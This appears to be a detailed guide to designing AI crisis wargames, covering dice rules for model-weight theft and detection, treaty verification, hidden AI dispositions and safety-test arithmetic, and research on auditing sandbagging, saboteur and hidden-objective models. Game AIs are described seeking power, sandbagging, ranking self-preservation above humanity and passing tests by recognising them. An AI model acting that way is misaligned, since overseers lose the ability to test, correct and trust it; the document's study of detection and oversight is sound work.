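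Uncertainty can make players more aggressive, or it can delay their response. In Robot Insurgency, uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. In the European sessions, which lacked agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, officials spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. Either reaction may be realistic, but the debate can easily take up a whole two-hour session. The briefing can prevent this by stating when the next evidence will arrive and when the decision is due: "The forensic results will take three days. The president needs your recommendation tonight."

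## How are spying, theft and deception played?

Players receive intelligence briefings without spending resources. When a team orders an operation, such as copying a rival's model, it uses up resources, the operation may fail, and the victim may find out. The control cell therefore needs rules for how many resources an operation uses, whether it works and who learns of it.

### Ordering an operation

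An order can fit in a few lines stating the team's target, what it wants, what it is committing and what it will do if accused. In the earlier example, the rival government might write: "Copy the weights of the lab's new model this month. We commit three dice. If anyone accuses us, we deny it." The order shouldn't explain how the spies get in, because the facilitator is judging a strategic decision, and rewarding technical detail would lead players to draft plans for real break-ins.

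In *Intelligence Rising*, an operation uses one of a team's two policy actions for the turn and draws on one of the team's powers. Teams use cyber power to hack rivals and to defend against hackers, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. The slides don't specify whether a team loses the power it commits, so a facilitator who borrows the system should decide this before play.

The amateur version in *AGI development role playing game* is stricter. Each round, a group may take up to two public actions but only one private action, which it reports only to the organisers. The game has five rounds, so a group gets at most five secret operations, and a group that uses one for theft can't take any other secret action that round.

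Teams can also get a rival's technology openly. Avin and colleagues list acquisitions and collaborations alongside espionage as ways their players obtained information and intellectual property. Most players will steal a small lab's technology if theft takes one action while buying the lab takes two actions and a turn of negotiation.

### Success, detection and attribution

Under *Intelligence Rising*'s dice rules, a team that rolls three dice has about a 70 per cent chance (19/27) of getting at least one 5 or 6. This is its chance of stealing the model if one success is enough, but the slides don't give the number required. If a theft needed two successes, the chance would fall to 26 per cent.

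Whether the lab notices is a separate matter. Suppose it has a one-in-three chance, whatever the result of the theft:

| | Lab doesn't notice | Lab notices |
|---|---|---|
| Theft succeeds | 47% | 23% |
| Theft fails | 20% | 10% |

When separate rolls decide whether a theft succeeds and whether the lab notices it, 70 per cent of the attempts that the lab notices have succeeded. A lab that finds an intruder therefore can't be sure its model is safe. If one roll decided both, with a hit meaning that the spies escape with the model and a miss meaning that the lab catches them, a lab that found an intruder would know its model was safe, and a thief with the model would know that nobody had noticed.

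Attribution needs a third ruling, because a lab can find signs of a break-in without knowing who was responsible. Suppose the facilitator rolls again whenever the lab notices something. On a 1, 2 or 3, the evidence points to the real thief. On a 4 or 5 it points to nobody, and on a 6 it points to someone innocent. Each attempt then has a one-in-six chance of being noticed and traced to the thief. The facilitator should roll out of sight and give the lab the evidence without confirming whether it is right.

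Repeated attempts make both theft and detection more likely. Over four independent attempts, a team has a 99 per cent chance of stealing the model at least once and an 80 per cent chance of being noticed at least once. The lab has a 52 per cent chance of tracing at least one attempt to the right party and a 20 per cent chance of blaming an innocent party at least once. In practice, a lab that notices the first attempt will improve its security, so the facilitator should make later attempts harder.

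These odds also depend on how often the facilitator rolls for detection. In a six-turn game, a theft on turn 2 has a 67 per cent chance of staying hidden to the end if the facilitator rolls once. If the facilitator rolls at the same odds every turn from the theft onwards, because staff keep checking the logs, that chance falls to 13 per cent.

With a fixed chance of detection, a team has no reason to keep an operation small. A designer can change this by having the lab notice the operation if any of the thief's dice shows a 1. With three dice, the thief succeeds unseen 45 per cent of the time. With six, the theft succeeds 91 per cent of the time, but unseen only 32 per cent of the time. Three dice are best for a thief who wants to succeed unseen, while a thief who only wants the model should use as many as possible.

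The lab also needs a way to protect itself, and without a rule for this, a team that invests in security gets nothing for it. *Cyber Maneuver, Operations, and Combat* (Dodson and Bradley, 2022) presents a double-blind cyber wargame in which both sides' units and networks have capability values that help decide the outcome when they clash. An AI exercise could subtract the lab's security from the attacker's cyber power to get the number of dice the attacker rolls. An attacker with 5 points facing a lab with 2 would roll three dice. If the lab had spent an action on raising its security to 4, the attacker would roll only one, and the chance of theft would drop from 70 to 33 per cent.

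### How much doubt about the culprit?

Doubt about who is responsible for an attack can dominate a session. A report in The Republic of Agora (2025) describes crisis scenarios in which uncertainty about the attacker's identity severely hampered players' options for a rapid response. Players were slower to act when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack. One participant described the need to stall while looking for the culprit as having to "hurry up and wait". Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency became more aggressive under uncertainty because they feared further attacks. A lab whose weights have been stolen may feel both pressures, because it doesn't know whom to accuse or whether the thief will return.

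An organiser who is short of time can remove doubt about the intelligence. In an exercise that its designers described in The Cipher Brief, teams had only 10 to 20 minutes to prepare a briefing for a mock president. The designers therefore stipulated that specific intelligence agencies had high confidence in their findings, which kept the teams focused on proposals the president could act on. As in RAND's exercise, players then don't have to weigh the evidence. That is a reasonable trade-off for an exercise about retaliation, but it would defeat the purpose of one about catching spies.

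Organisers who leave the culprit in doubt can plant several kinds of clues. According to SC Media, a UN game about cyberattacks is meant to teach diplomats that technical attribution is complex, and that the attacker's possible motives, the severity of the incident and geopolitical concerns all matter. In the example, the lab could learn that the intruder ignored its customer data and went straight for the model. This would make an ordinary criminal less likely, but the lab still couldn't tell whether the intruder was a foreign government or a competitor.

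### What does a thief gain?

The control cell also has to decide how useful the stolen material is. A thief with a model's weights can run it on the first day. Stealing algorithmic secrets, meaning the methods a lab uses to train its models, lets the thief build new models more cheaply but provides nothing to run right away. If the lab finishes a successor on turn 4, weights stolen on turn 2 are a generation behind, but stolen training methods may still be useful.

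Neither kind of theft provides computing power. In *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, China steals the leading American lab's weights because it is falling behind in software. It has already gathered about a tenth of the world's AI-relevant computing power in one development zone and can run the weights there. A facilitator who gives the whole American lead to a country with few chips is being too generous. A simple correction is to let the thief match the victim's capability but scale the thief's research speed to its own computing power.

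A lab that spots a spy early could let the spy take a deliberately damaged copy. The facilitator then has to record both what the thief has and what the thief thinks it has. The thief's next briefing should report only what its engineers would see when they test the copy.

### Theft in 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that espionage was widespread across their 43 games, and that the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. This is the best evidence available on how players behave when theft is optional, but like the facilitators' other recollections, it may overstate dramatic events, which people tend to remember better than quiet turns. The facilitators completed a form for 17 of the games that asked how prominent espionage and cyber operations had been, but the finding may rest on memory alone for the other 26.

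The central operation in one online game was a secret build-up rather than a theft. China's player, who had played before, used secret actions from the first round to increase China's cyber power in ways that would be hard to trace. China started with 5 points to the United States' 4 and was aiming for the three-point lead that wins the game. It rolled badly in the first two rounds, but it had committed so much that it still gained recurring benefits and came close enough to winning to alarm the US team.

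Meanwhile, China's player promoted international agreement on safe AI, partly to distract the US team from looking for signs of the build-up. The player had expected opponents from an AI safety course to be kind and cooperative, and had asked to play China in order to outmanoeuvre them. So the game is good evidence that a ruthless team can exploit trusting ones under these rules, but much weaker evidence of how China would behave.

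### Theft as a starting fact

Some organisers write the theft into the starting scenario. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes an early version of its exercise, which starts in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, and China has already stolen the weights and is running its own copy. The designers started there because it was the last point in their scenario that felt to them anything like a robust prediction. They thought it unlikely that any leading company would become secure enough to stop China in the near future.

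Starting with the theft saves time and gives every group the same problem. It suits an exercise about what governments do once two countries have the same model. But the lab's players never get to choose between security and speed, which may be a real company's most important decision. Theft is also built into every session, so it can't be counted as a finding. The designers' report that there were "always cyberattacks" in more than 30 runs is more informative, since players evidently kept attacking after the most valuable target, the model, had been stolen.

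The description leaves open whether the American players know about the theft when play begins. If they do, they will spend the first turn retaliating and tightening security. Otherwise, the control cell must keep the theft secret and decide when to reveal it.

Contrary Research sets its game in a world inspired by *AI 2027* and gives players a timeline in which China steals the weights in a two-hour cyberattack in early 2027. It also tells them that their actions will change events. Because players can read about the theft before it happens, the lab's team knows which country to guard against and roughly when. A designer who wants the theft to be a surprise should keep it off the timeline.

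### Bluffs, false claims and broken agreements

Teams also deceive each other without stealing anything. Contrary Research tells its players that results depend partly on their ability to negotiate "(or deceive)". For a bluff to work, the facilitator has to attribute each claim to the team that made it. "The lab's new model is safe" sounds like ground truth when the facilitator reads it out, so the facilitator ends up vouching for a claim that may be false. "The lab says its new model is safe" leaves the other teams to judge.

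Lying should also carry a risk of exposure. The lab might claim its model is twice as capable as it really is, hoping to scare the government out of seizing the company. If nobody can check, every lab will make the same claim, and the other teams will soon ignore them all. The facilitator can let any team use an action to demand a demonstration. The lab then has to refuse, which looks bad, or stage one, which may fail in public. Teams can also check for theft. When the rival lab unveils a stolen model as "home-grown" on turn 4, the first lab can use an action to compare it with its own.

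Agreements give teams more opportunities to deceive each other. In the online game, the four teams negotiated for six years of game time and agreed to stop most research into new AI capabilities, but the agreement had no arbiter. The US team became worried about China's cyber power and privately told Alphabet that it would ignore the company's development of autonomous cyber weapons, which the agreement banned. Alphabet worked towards artificial general intelligence instead. The US team had deceived its treaty partners and been deceived by its own company in a single turn, and the other teams blamed it for both breaches.

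A facilitator can easily miss private side deals like this. If teams must send the control cell one line about every private promise, the facilitator can establish in the debrief who broke which one. Some players will leave a promise out, but the other party to the deal has a reason to report it.

Verification can use the same dice as theft, with the roles reversed. Each action a team spends on inspecting a treaty partner could give it one die, with a 5 or 6 finding any cheating. One action a turn would catch a cheat a third of the time, two would do so 56 per cent of the time and three 70 per cent. Teams in *Intelligence Rising* have fewer than three actions a turn, so they would have to pool their inspections to reach three. If the forbidden project takes two turns and the other teams spend a total of one action a turn on inspection, the cheat has a 44 per cent chance of finishing before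 anyone notices.

Inspections can also produce false alarms. If three honest parties are each inspected once a turn for four turns, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate per inspection, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one of them is wrongly accused. A treaty can then collapse although nobody has broken it, so the facilitator should let the accused team offer a second inspection before the others retaliate.

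### Is theft common because it is realistic, or because it is cheap?

Players might steal models because real spies would, or because the rules make stealing more efficient than research. The time and researchers each option requires in these games point towards the second explanation. Suppose a team is two levels behind the leader on the technology chart, has four researchers and needs one success to gain a level. Catching up by research takes about 2.5 turns on average. Stealing the leader's model with three dice takes about 1.4 turns and leaves all four researchers free for other work. If each turn covers two years, theft saves the team roughly two years.

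With the odds used above, a theft succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the victim traces it to the thief 17 per cent of the time, so a team that weighs gains against losses will keep stealing unless the penalty for being caught is more than four times as large as the benefit of the stolen model. But in the early structured games that Avin and colleagues describe, other players sometimes excused espionage and sabotage once they all faced a common threat.

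Instructions to players can also raise the number of thefts. Avin and colleagues told players in their unstructured games to be realistic but not overly conservative. For example, they said that one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening. This is a sensible way to explore surprising futures, but it also means that the organisers encouraged some of the dramatic actions.

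Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI. This may have made play more realistic, since such players might avoid moves they found absurd. But people who know about AI may not know what an intelligence service can do, and only four of the games were for groups from AI companies. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project forecasts weak lab security, and its exercise takes that forecast as given. Contrary Research borrowed the theft in its game from the same scenario, so the two games shouldn't count as independent opinions.

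Evidence about real labs doesn't settle the matter either. The gaps that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring concern the company's own AI agents, so they don't show that a foreign government could steal a model. A count of known thefts would be too low by an unknown amount, because labs can't report thefts they haven't noticed, and California's law doesn't require them to report a theft of weights that hasn't hurt anyone.

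Theft is plausible enough to belong in an AI crisis exercise, but its frequency in games is very weak evidence of its frequency in the world. Designers can test how much of it their own rules produce by running the same scenario with several groups, some of which need one action to steal while others need two actions and a turn of preparation. If theft becomes rare under the harder rule, the easier rule was responsible for much of it. If players keep stealing, they must have reasons for wanting the model that the easier rule doesn't explain, and the organisers can ask about them.

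## How is a model's true disposition kept from the players?

A team that steals a model can run it to learn what it can do, but even the lab that trained it may not know its disposition. In an exercise, the designer chooses who decides the disposition and who else is told.

| Who knows the disposition | What players experience | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person playing the AI, and the control cell | One player pursues hidden goals while the others decide whether to trust that player | The player's manner or choices give the goals away |
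| The control cell alone | Players investigate an AI whose goals nobody at the table knows | The control cell gives the answer away when it replies to questions |
| Nobody, until a later ruling | Players act on suspicions that no evidence can settle yet | The ruling contradicts earlier test results |
| Everyone | Players work out how to contain a known danger | Players prepare for the danger before their characters would have noticed it |

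### Who holds the secret?

If the person playing the AI knows its disposition, they can plan a deception over several turns, and the other players have to decide whether to believe someone sitting across the table. The control cell also has to know the disposition, because it rules on safety tests.

The secret can leak through the AI player's behaviour. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small game with this problem. A player can ask each of two chatbots up to four questions, knowing that the software has secretly given one of them permission to deceive. In a three-day public trial in Italian, players completed 415 sessions and picked the deceiver 56.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A simple rule based on the wording of the answers reached 75.6 per cent, because the deceptive chatbot's answers were shorter, more hedged and less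 helpful, which most players evidently overlooked.

People and chatbots probably give themselves away differently, so these rates don't carry over to a tabletop exercise, but two of the game's devices do. First, in one scenario the honest chatbot is also hiding an embarrassing malfunction, which it discloses only if the player presses it, so evasive answers don't prove that a chatbot is deceptive. An exercise designer could likewise give an aligned AI a harmless secret, such as a customer's confidential plans. Second, the deceptive chatbot is allowed to lie but doesn't have to, so no single trick question can expose it.

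If only the control cell knows the disposition, the exercise may not need an AI player. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues never revealed why the AI agents had attacked. The agents didn't communicate, so players had to guess their goals. The players said they needed a better understanding of what might motivate a rogue AI. If organisers want players to learn from guessing, they have to choose a goal in advance and reveal it in the debrief.

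An exercise with an AI player can use this arrangement too. The control cell gives the player instructions each turn, such as "Recommend the cheaper data centre", without explaining the goal behind them. The player can't reveal a goal they don't know, but they have little to decide and must ask the control cell about anything the instructions don't cover.

Facilitators can leave the model's disposition undecided and rule on it later. This takes the least preparation, but their rulings may be inconsistent, as they were in *Intelligence Rising*. Ruling late also tempts facilitators to make the AI dangerous because that makes a better ending.

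If everyone knows the disposition, players can spend the whole session on their response. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a participant's account of a game in which the AI "went conspicuously rogue" partway through. The players, who included well-known AI thinkers and former officials, shut AI down internationally by unplugging the servers. The shutdown took a few months, and they still lost because by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The loss was partly a judgement, since the players largely agreed at the end that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. But the slow shutdown hurt them, and a designer who wants to study shutdowns could reveal the disposition on turn 1.

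### How does the AI Futures Project choose the AI's goals?

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the AI's goals are chosen at random. Adler rolled dice for them, and another participant describes a draw from aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. In one game, the AI combined loyalty to its developer's published rules with short-sighted reward hacking, a mix that a participant considered optimistic.

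Choosing the AI's goals at random keeps players from reasoning that the organisers must have picked a dangerous AI because it makes a better story. This works only if an aligned AI is a real possibility and the players know it. A group that copies the method should announce the odds but roll out of sight. It should also draw new goals for every session, so that returning players don't already know them.

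Adler's AI wasn't evil, but if it had to choose between preserving itself and doing what was right for humanity, it would preserve itself. This is a good instruction for a player because it ranks the two goals, so the player knows what to do when they conflict. It also makes the disposition easy to hide, because the AI can behave exactly as an aligned AI would, without lying, until somebody threatens to shut it down.

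### An aligned AI that looked dangerous

In another game, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever the Western powers tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the AI player explained that they had been trying to ensure a smooth transition to a world with artificial general intelligence. This account comes from someone who had heard the story told, so some details may be embellished.

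The players' mistake was understandable, because an AI that admits to holding back could be hiding almost anything. AIs have also held back in other games. In one, an American AI refused to help develop more capable AI until people it trusted took charge of the labs. In another, misaligned AIs refused to build superintelligent successors that they didn't expect to be able to control. Because both aligned and misaligned AIs have held back, players who see an AI do so should ask about its reasons before drawing conclusions about its disposition.

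The control cell can't do much about such a misunderstanding during play without revealing the secret. In the debrief, it can ask each player when they decided the AI was misaligned and what convinced them.

### A power-seeking AI that passed its tests

In the AI Futures game "Optimal China", China was competent, feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and refused to accept American dominance in AI. The other players acted roughly as they expected the real labs, governments and safety researchers to act. According to a participant, the AI strongly sought power but kept to some ethical limits. The American labs tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed, so they missed the problem, and the AIs won easily.

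Better tests might not have changed the outcome. The participant mainly blamed China's weak bargaining position, since it had little to offer an American government and a leading lab that didn't share its fears. The AIs also gained power largely through persuasion, because everyone who mattered had AI advisers. The participant doubted real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises, but thought real evaluators lack good tests for persuasion and power-seeking.

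The game also gives reason to doubt that an AI has one fixed disposition. The player portrayed the AI as partly motivated to follow its developer's rules, using OpenAI's published rules as a guide. Principles such as human rights took priority over instructions from whoever operated the system. During a power struggle at an American lab, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. Copies of the AI with different instructions often came into conflict.

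A designer might therefore need several disposition rows in the visibility table. A few are usually enough, because the five largest groups of AIs in this game controlled about 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The control cell may also have to update the rows during play. For example, if AI advisers persuade a lab to rewrite its rules, the next model may share the advisers' values.

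### How should the control cell answer a lab that tests its model?

Suppose the opening draw gives the lab's model an even chance of being misaligned. The lab orders a safety test that flags 60 per cent of misaligned models and 10 per cent of aligned ones. Here is what happens to 100 labs in this position:

| | Test flags the model | Test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 misaligned models | 30 | 20 |
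| 50 aligned models | 5 | 45 |
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 86% | 31% |

By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the chance that the model is misaligned from 50 to 86 per cent, and a clean result lowers it to 31 per cent. A lab that treats a clean result as proof of safety will be wrong nearly a third of the time.

The control cell can answer the lab in five steps:

1. Ask what the lab is testing for, and write it down.
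2. Look up the model's disposition and how often this test flags such a model.
3. Roll a ten-sided die out of sight. The test flags a misaligned model on a 1 to 6 and an aligned one only on a 1.
4. Tell the lab what its staff saw, such as "The model gave no deceptive answers in 400 trials". The control cell should avoid "The model is safe", because that is a conclusion for the players to draw.
5. Log the disposition, the roll and the wording for the debrief.

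Instead of rolling dice for the test result, the control cell could let the AI player decide how the model behaves in the test. This gives the AI player a more interesting role, but the result depends on how well that person lies, and nobody can tell the lab how reliable its test is. An aligned AI player might fail the test on purpose. Dice are better when the exercise is about how people use test results.

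Players will often want to repeat a test. If the results are independent, a second clean result lowers the chance of misalignment from 31 to 16 per cent. But if the model passed because it recognised the test, it will pass again, and the chance stays at 31 per cent. The control cell should decide which applies before the lab asks for a second test.

A lab may also choose which results to pass on. Suppose it runs up to three independent tests and reports only the first clean result to the government. A misaligned model has a 78 per cent chance of passing at least once, and an aligned one is almost certain to. If the government hears that the model passed, the chance of misalignment is still 44 per cent, only slightly below the initial 50 per cent. The government should therefore ask how many tests the lab ran.

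Retraining causes a similar problem. Suppose the lab retrains every model that the test flags, and this aligns half of the misaligned ones but only teaches the other half to pass. Of the 35 flagged models in the table, 20 are now aligned, including the 5 that were aligned all along, and 15 are still misaligned. On a repeat test, 18 of the 20 aligned models pass, as do all 15 misaligned ones. A model that passes after retraining therefore has a 45 per cent chance of being misaligned, compared with 31 per cent for one that passed the first time. In the visibility table, the safety staff know about the retraining before the lab's leaders do.

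A single detection rate can also obscure which kinds of misalignment a test detects well. Suppose half of the misaligned models would commit flagrant misconduct and the other half would seek power quietly, as in "Optimal China". A test that flags 95 per cent of the flagrant ones and 25 per cent of the quiet ones flags 60 per cent of misaligned models overall. After a clean result, the chance of flagrant misalignment falls from 25 to 2 per cent, but the chance of quiet power-seeking rises from 25 to 29 per cent.

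The same arithmetic lets a facilitator leave the disposition undecided without contradicting earlier tests. The test flags 35 of the 100 models, so the facilitator gives the lab a flag with a probability of 35 per cent. When a ruling is needed, the facilitator rolls for the disposition, with an 86 per cent chance of misalignment after a flag and a 31 per cent chance after a clean result. Over many games, this produces the same outcomes as rolling for the disposition at the start. The method suits exercises without an AI player, who would need to know the AI's goals from turn 1.

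### Should the AI's capability be secret too?

In Adler's game, the AI became more capable every round at the pace of a published forecast, so anyone who knew the forecast could estimate how strong it was. A game designer who took part in a test of *The Endgame* proposed keeping the AI's current capability private. In this design, the AI players start mostly as spectators and gain abilities as the labs build better models, until they become almost unstoppable. The designer argues that people fear misaligned superintelligence because it is likely to sneak up on them, and that it can't do so in a game where everyone can see how strong it is.

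Secrecy would also let the AI player sandbag, or hide what it can do, since the other players wouldn't know its abilities. But secrecy makes more work for the control cell. If the AI breaks into a bank and nobody knew it could, the other players may think the facilitator is making things up. The control cell should write down in advance what the AI can do at each level, and show the list in the debrief.

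Complete secrecy would be unrealistic because labs measure what their models can do. A fair rule is that a test reveals a model's minimum ability. If the model can finish five-day research tasks but deliberately fails anything longer than two days, the lab learns that it can handle at least two-day tasks. The AI can't fake a higher level than it has, and it reveals its real level if anyone sees it use its full ability.

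A determined lab should also have a way to uncover hidden capability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a small amount of extra training on a task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model they studied. Those models were deliberately simple stand-ins, and models that sandbag for their own reasons may be harder to deal with. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. In an exercise, the lab could use an action to learn the model's true capability, but it wouldn't learn whether the model had been hiding anything.

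Adler acknowledged that a human playing the AI can't think of everything a superintelligence would. One suggestion is to let an online audience play the AI together, so that the AI's side can do more thinking than the human teams. This might produce better plans, but many more people would then know the AI's goals and capability, and any of them could tell a player in the room.

### What happens when researchers hide a disposition in a real model?

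In a tabletop exercise, the model is imaginary and the control cell makes up its test results. Researchers have also run games with real models. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind auditing game in which one team trained a model to have a hidden objective and four other teams tried to find it.

The first team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about a set of 52 made-up flaws in reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. The model went on to exploit others, which showed that it had learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The team also trained it never to admit having this objective.

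The investigating teams knew something was wrong with the model, but not what. After a period of open investigation, they received one example of its odd behaviour. They had to explain the cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three of the four teams found the objective and the full list of flaws. The best team found the training documents that described the flaws after only 90 minutes of one researcher's work. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

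Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and noted that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a model. The result is still a reason for exercise designers to let players ask how the lab trained its model as well as how the model behaves.

Unlike a tabletop exercise, the auditing game didn't require anyone to invent error rates, because the investigators made real mistakes about a real model. But they didn't have to decide whether to shut the model down or warn the government. They also knew from the start that the model had a problem, so they couldn't wrongly accuse a harmless one.

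Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, made that mistake possible in their game later in 2025. One team prepared five models, two that were sandbagging and three harmless decoys with distracting habits. An opposing team of three or four people had to tell them apart, and a referee enforced the rules and judged the answers. In 160 person-hours, the opposing team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right.

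The first-phase flags mainly show that five models are too few to estimate error rates, because a flag, taken literally, would have been a sign that a model was harmless. The researchers declined to give any error rates. Even so, a designer who thinks a 10 per cent false alarm rate is pessimistic should take the result into account.

Other auditors have done better against models that didn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, used the transcripts to identify all five correctly within two hours. The agent's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other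 two, but that evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts.

AI agents have also played auditing games without human help. Unlike people, an agent can replay a game without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an agent solved the original game 13 per cent of the time, or 42 per cent when researchers pooled the findings of many runs. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may be too high.

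*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. Its agent found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time by chatting with the model, and 58 per cent with the best additional tool. The agent had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so these rates don't measure false alarms. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the behaviour into the model, so a designer shouldn't treat 58 per cent as the detection rate for real models.

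Testing methods are still changing. In April 2026, a post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced a technique for training models to report behaviours they had learned in earlier training. An exercise set in 2028 could reasonably include a better test than one set today, as long as the organisers decide its error rates before play.

Exercise organisers could use a real model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public version of the model from Anthropic's game, along with its training data, though they didn't run an auditing game with it. Investigating a model during play would take up most of a session and require expert players, so printing a dozen transcripts from an audit beforehand would be easier. Players acting as the lab's safety staff would get the transcripts, and those acting as its leaders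 would get a one-page summary that leaves out the worst transcripts. The organisers could then see whether the staff convince the leaders before the model goes into use.

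## Can software or a language model run the control cell?

Every secret adds to the control cell's workload, so designers have started to automate parts of it. Ordinary software can route messages and record who knows what. A language model can try to draft briefings and decide outcomes, but it may reveal secrets in its drafts and give different rulings on the same order.

### Messages and records

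A program can store the visibility table as a database with one entry for each fact and each team. If the facilitator requests everything the lab's leaders know on turn 4 of the earlier example, the program leaves out the theft, because the lab doesn't learn of it until turn 5. The same request always gets the same answer, so a leaked secret means someone made a wrong entry, which the organisers can find and correct.

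The program can also collect secret orders, roll dice out of sight, keep the log and release every team's briefing at the same time, so that the timing doesn't reveal who has a secret. But it can't work out that the lab would notice the theft on turn 5 rather than turn 4, so someone has to decide that and enter it.

Better records would help existing exercises. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project described the limits of its exercise to Sentinel, a group that prepares for global catastrophes. He wanted to track each company's best public AI and each project's computing power more systematically, according to Sentinel's *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, posted in January 2025. To keep things simple, his team only graphed the best internal AI at each project. A spreadsheet could also record the public AIs and computing power.

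### How do existing systems separate players' information?

Snow Globe is a program for playing open-ended wargames with language models. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, developed it. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe how it works. A person or a model can take any role, including control, and a turn goes as follows:

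1. Control sends each player the "history", a written record of the game so far, along with a description of their character and a question about what they will do.
2. The players answer without seeing one another's plans. If a team is playing, each member answers and a leader combines the answers.
3. Control gives all the plans to a language model and tells it to weave them into one story of the next month, including unexpected consequences.
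4. The story becomes part of the history, and the next turn starts.

In a game without secrets, everyone shares one history. To hide information, organisers can give each player or team a separate and possibly incomplete history. This is a good basis for a closed game, but the paper gives no rule for dividing the story in step 4. If the lab secretly rents computing power while the rival government steals its model, a story that combines both plans contains both secrets. Copying it into both histories would reveal each side's secret to the other.

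In April 2025, the CIA and In-Q-Tel used Snow Globe for a game in which six people worked on a fictional geopolitical crisis with AI assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) doesn't mention whether the players had secrets from each other or what each assistant could read. A group that copies the format should find out, because players may tell an assistant things they are hiding from everyone else.

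Sentinel's own tool, *grim*, is a bot on the messaging service Telegram. A player types ACTION to do something, INFO to ask what they would already know, or FEED to add a fact for the game to treat as true. One set of model calls lists possible outcomes of an action with their probabilities and picks one at random. Another call turns the result into a story. Sentinel describes players joining a chat but doesn't mention private channels, so *grim* seems to suit open games. In a closed game, only the control cell should be able to use FEED, because otherwise any player could change the ground truth.

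In 2025 the AI Futures Project was looking for a developer to build an online version of its exercise, which it hoped millions of people would eventually play. Language models could play the other characters, so the game wouldn't need a facilitator. It is unknown how the game would keep each character's secrets from the others.

*Rehearsing the Future* describes an existing, smaller single-player game about misinformation during an election. The player has secret objectives, and one AI game master tells the story and controls all the other characters. The game's makers don't describe anything that stops those characters from acting on the player's secret objectives. They also question whether an AI should do the scoring, and suggest combining digital tools with in-person exercises.

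### How does a language model give secrets away?

A model's output depends on its context, which is all the text it has received, including instructions, documents and earlier messages. Suppose an organiser puts the whole visibility table and every team's secret orders into one context, then asks for the lab's briefing and forbids any mention of the theft of model weights. The briefing may leave out the theft but still suggest that the lab review access to its data centre. If the same model also plays the head of the rival lab, that character may turn down a partnership because of a theft they haven't heard about yet.

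Experiments have produced both kinds of leak. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, asked models to write a short story without hinting at a secret word they had been given. No story contained the word. But a second model, given a word and two stories, picked the story that went with the word up to 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A story written with the secret "lighthouse" featured a spiral staircase and a great lens. When the researchers told models to avoid anything associated with the word, most avoided it so thoroughly that the avoidance was itself a clue.

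How much the models leaked depended on the type of writing. They didn't leak the secret in short jokes, and only one of the five models tested on five-paragraph essays leaked it noticeably. Organisers should therefore ask for short briefings in a fixed format and avoid atmospheric stories. A briefing may still be riskier than an essay, because the secret in a crisis exercise is closely related to the briefing's subject.

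The second kind of leak, in which characters use facts they shouldn't know, can be much larger. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes, each with a twin that differed only in the hidden fact. In one scene, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A companion then asks the character what they said. Zhang counted how often replies included the hidden fact from their own scene, then subtracted how often they included the twin's fact, to cancel out lucky guesses.

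When playing a character, eleven models with publicly available weights used speech the character couldn't understand at a rate 67 percentage points above chance. The figure was 72 points both for speech the character couldn't hear and for private messages to other people. Most models answered correctly when Zhang asked whether the character could have heard or understood the speech, but they used it anyway. Hidden facts also changed where characters chose to search, so a facilitator who checks only what a character says could miss this kind of leak.

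Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely leaked. This is encouraging, but the tests covered overheard speech, not private messages, which matter more in a closed game. The low leakage could also depend on layout. Rearranging the input and rewording the instructions raised leakage from zero to 21 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from almost zero to 13 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. An organiser who tests a system and finds no leaks could still cause leaks later by reformatting the visibility table.

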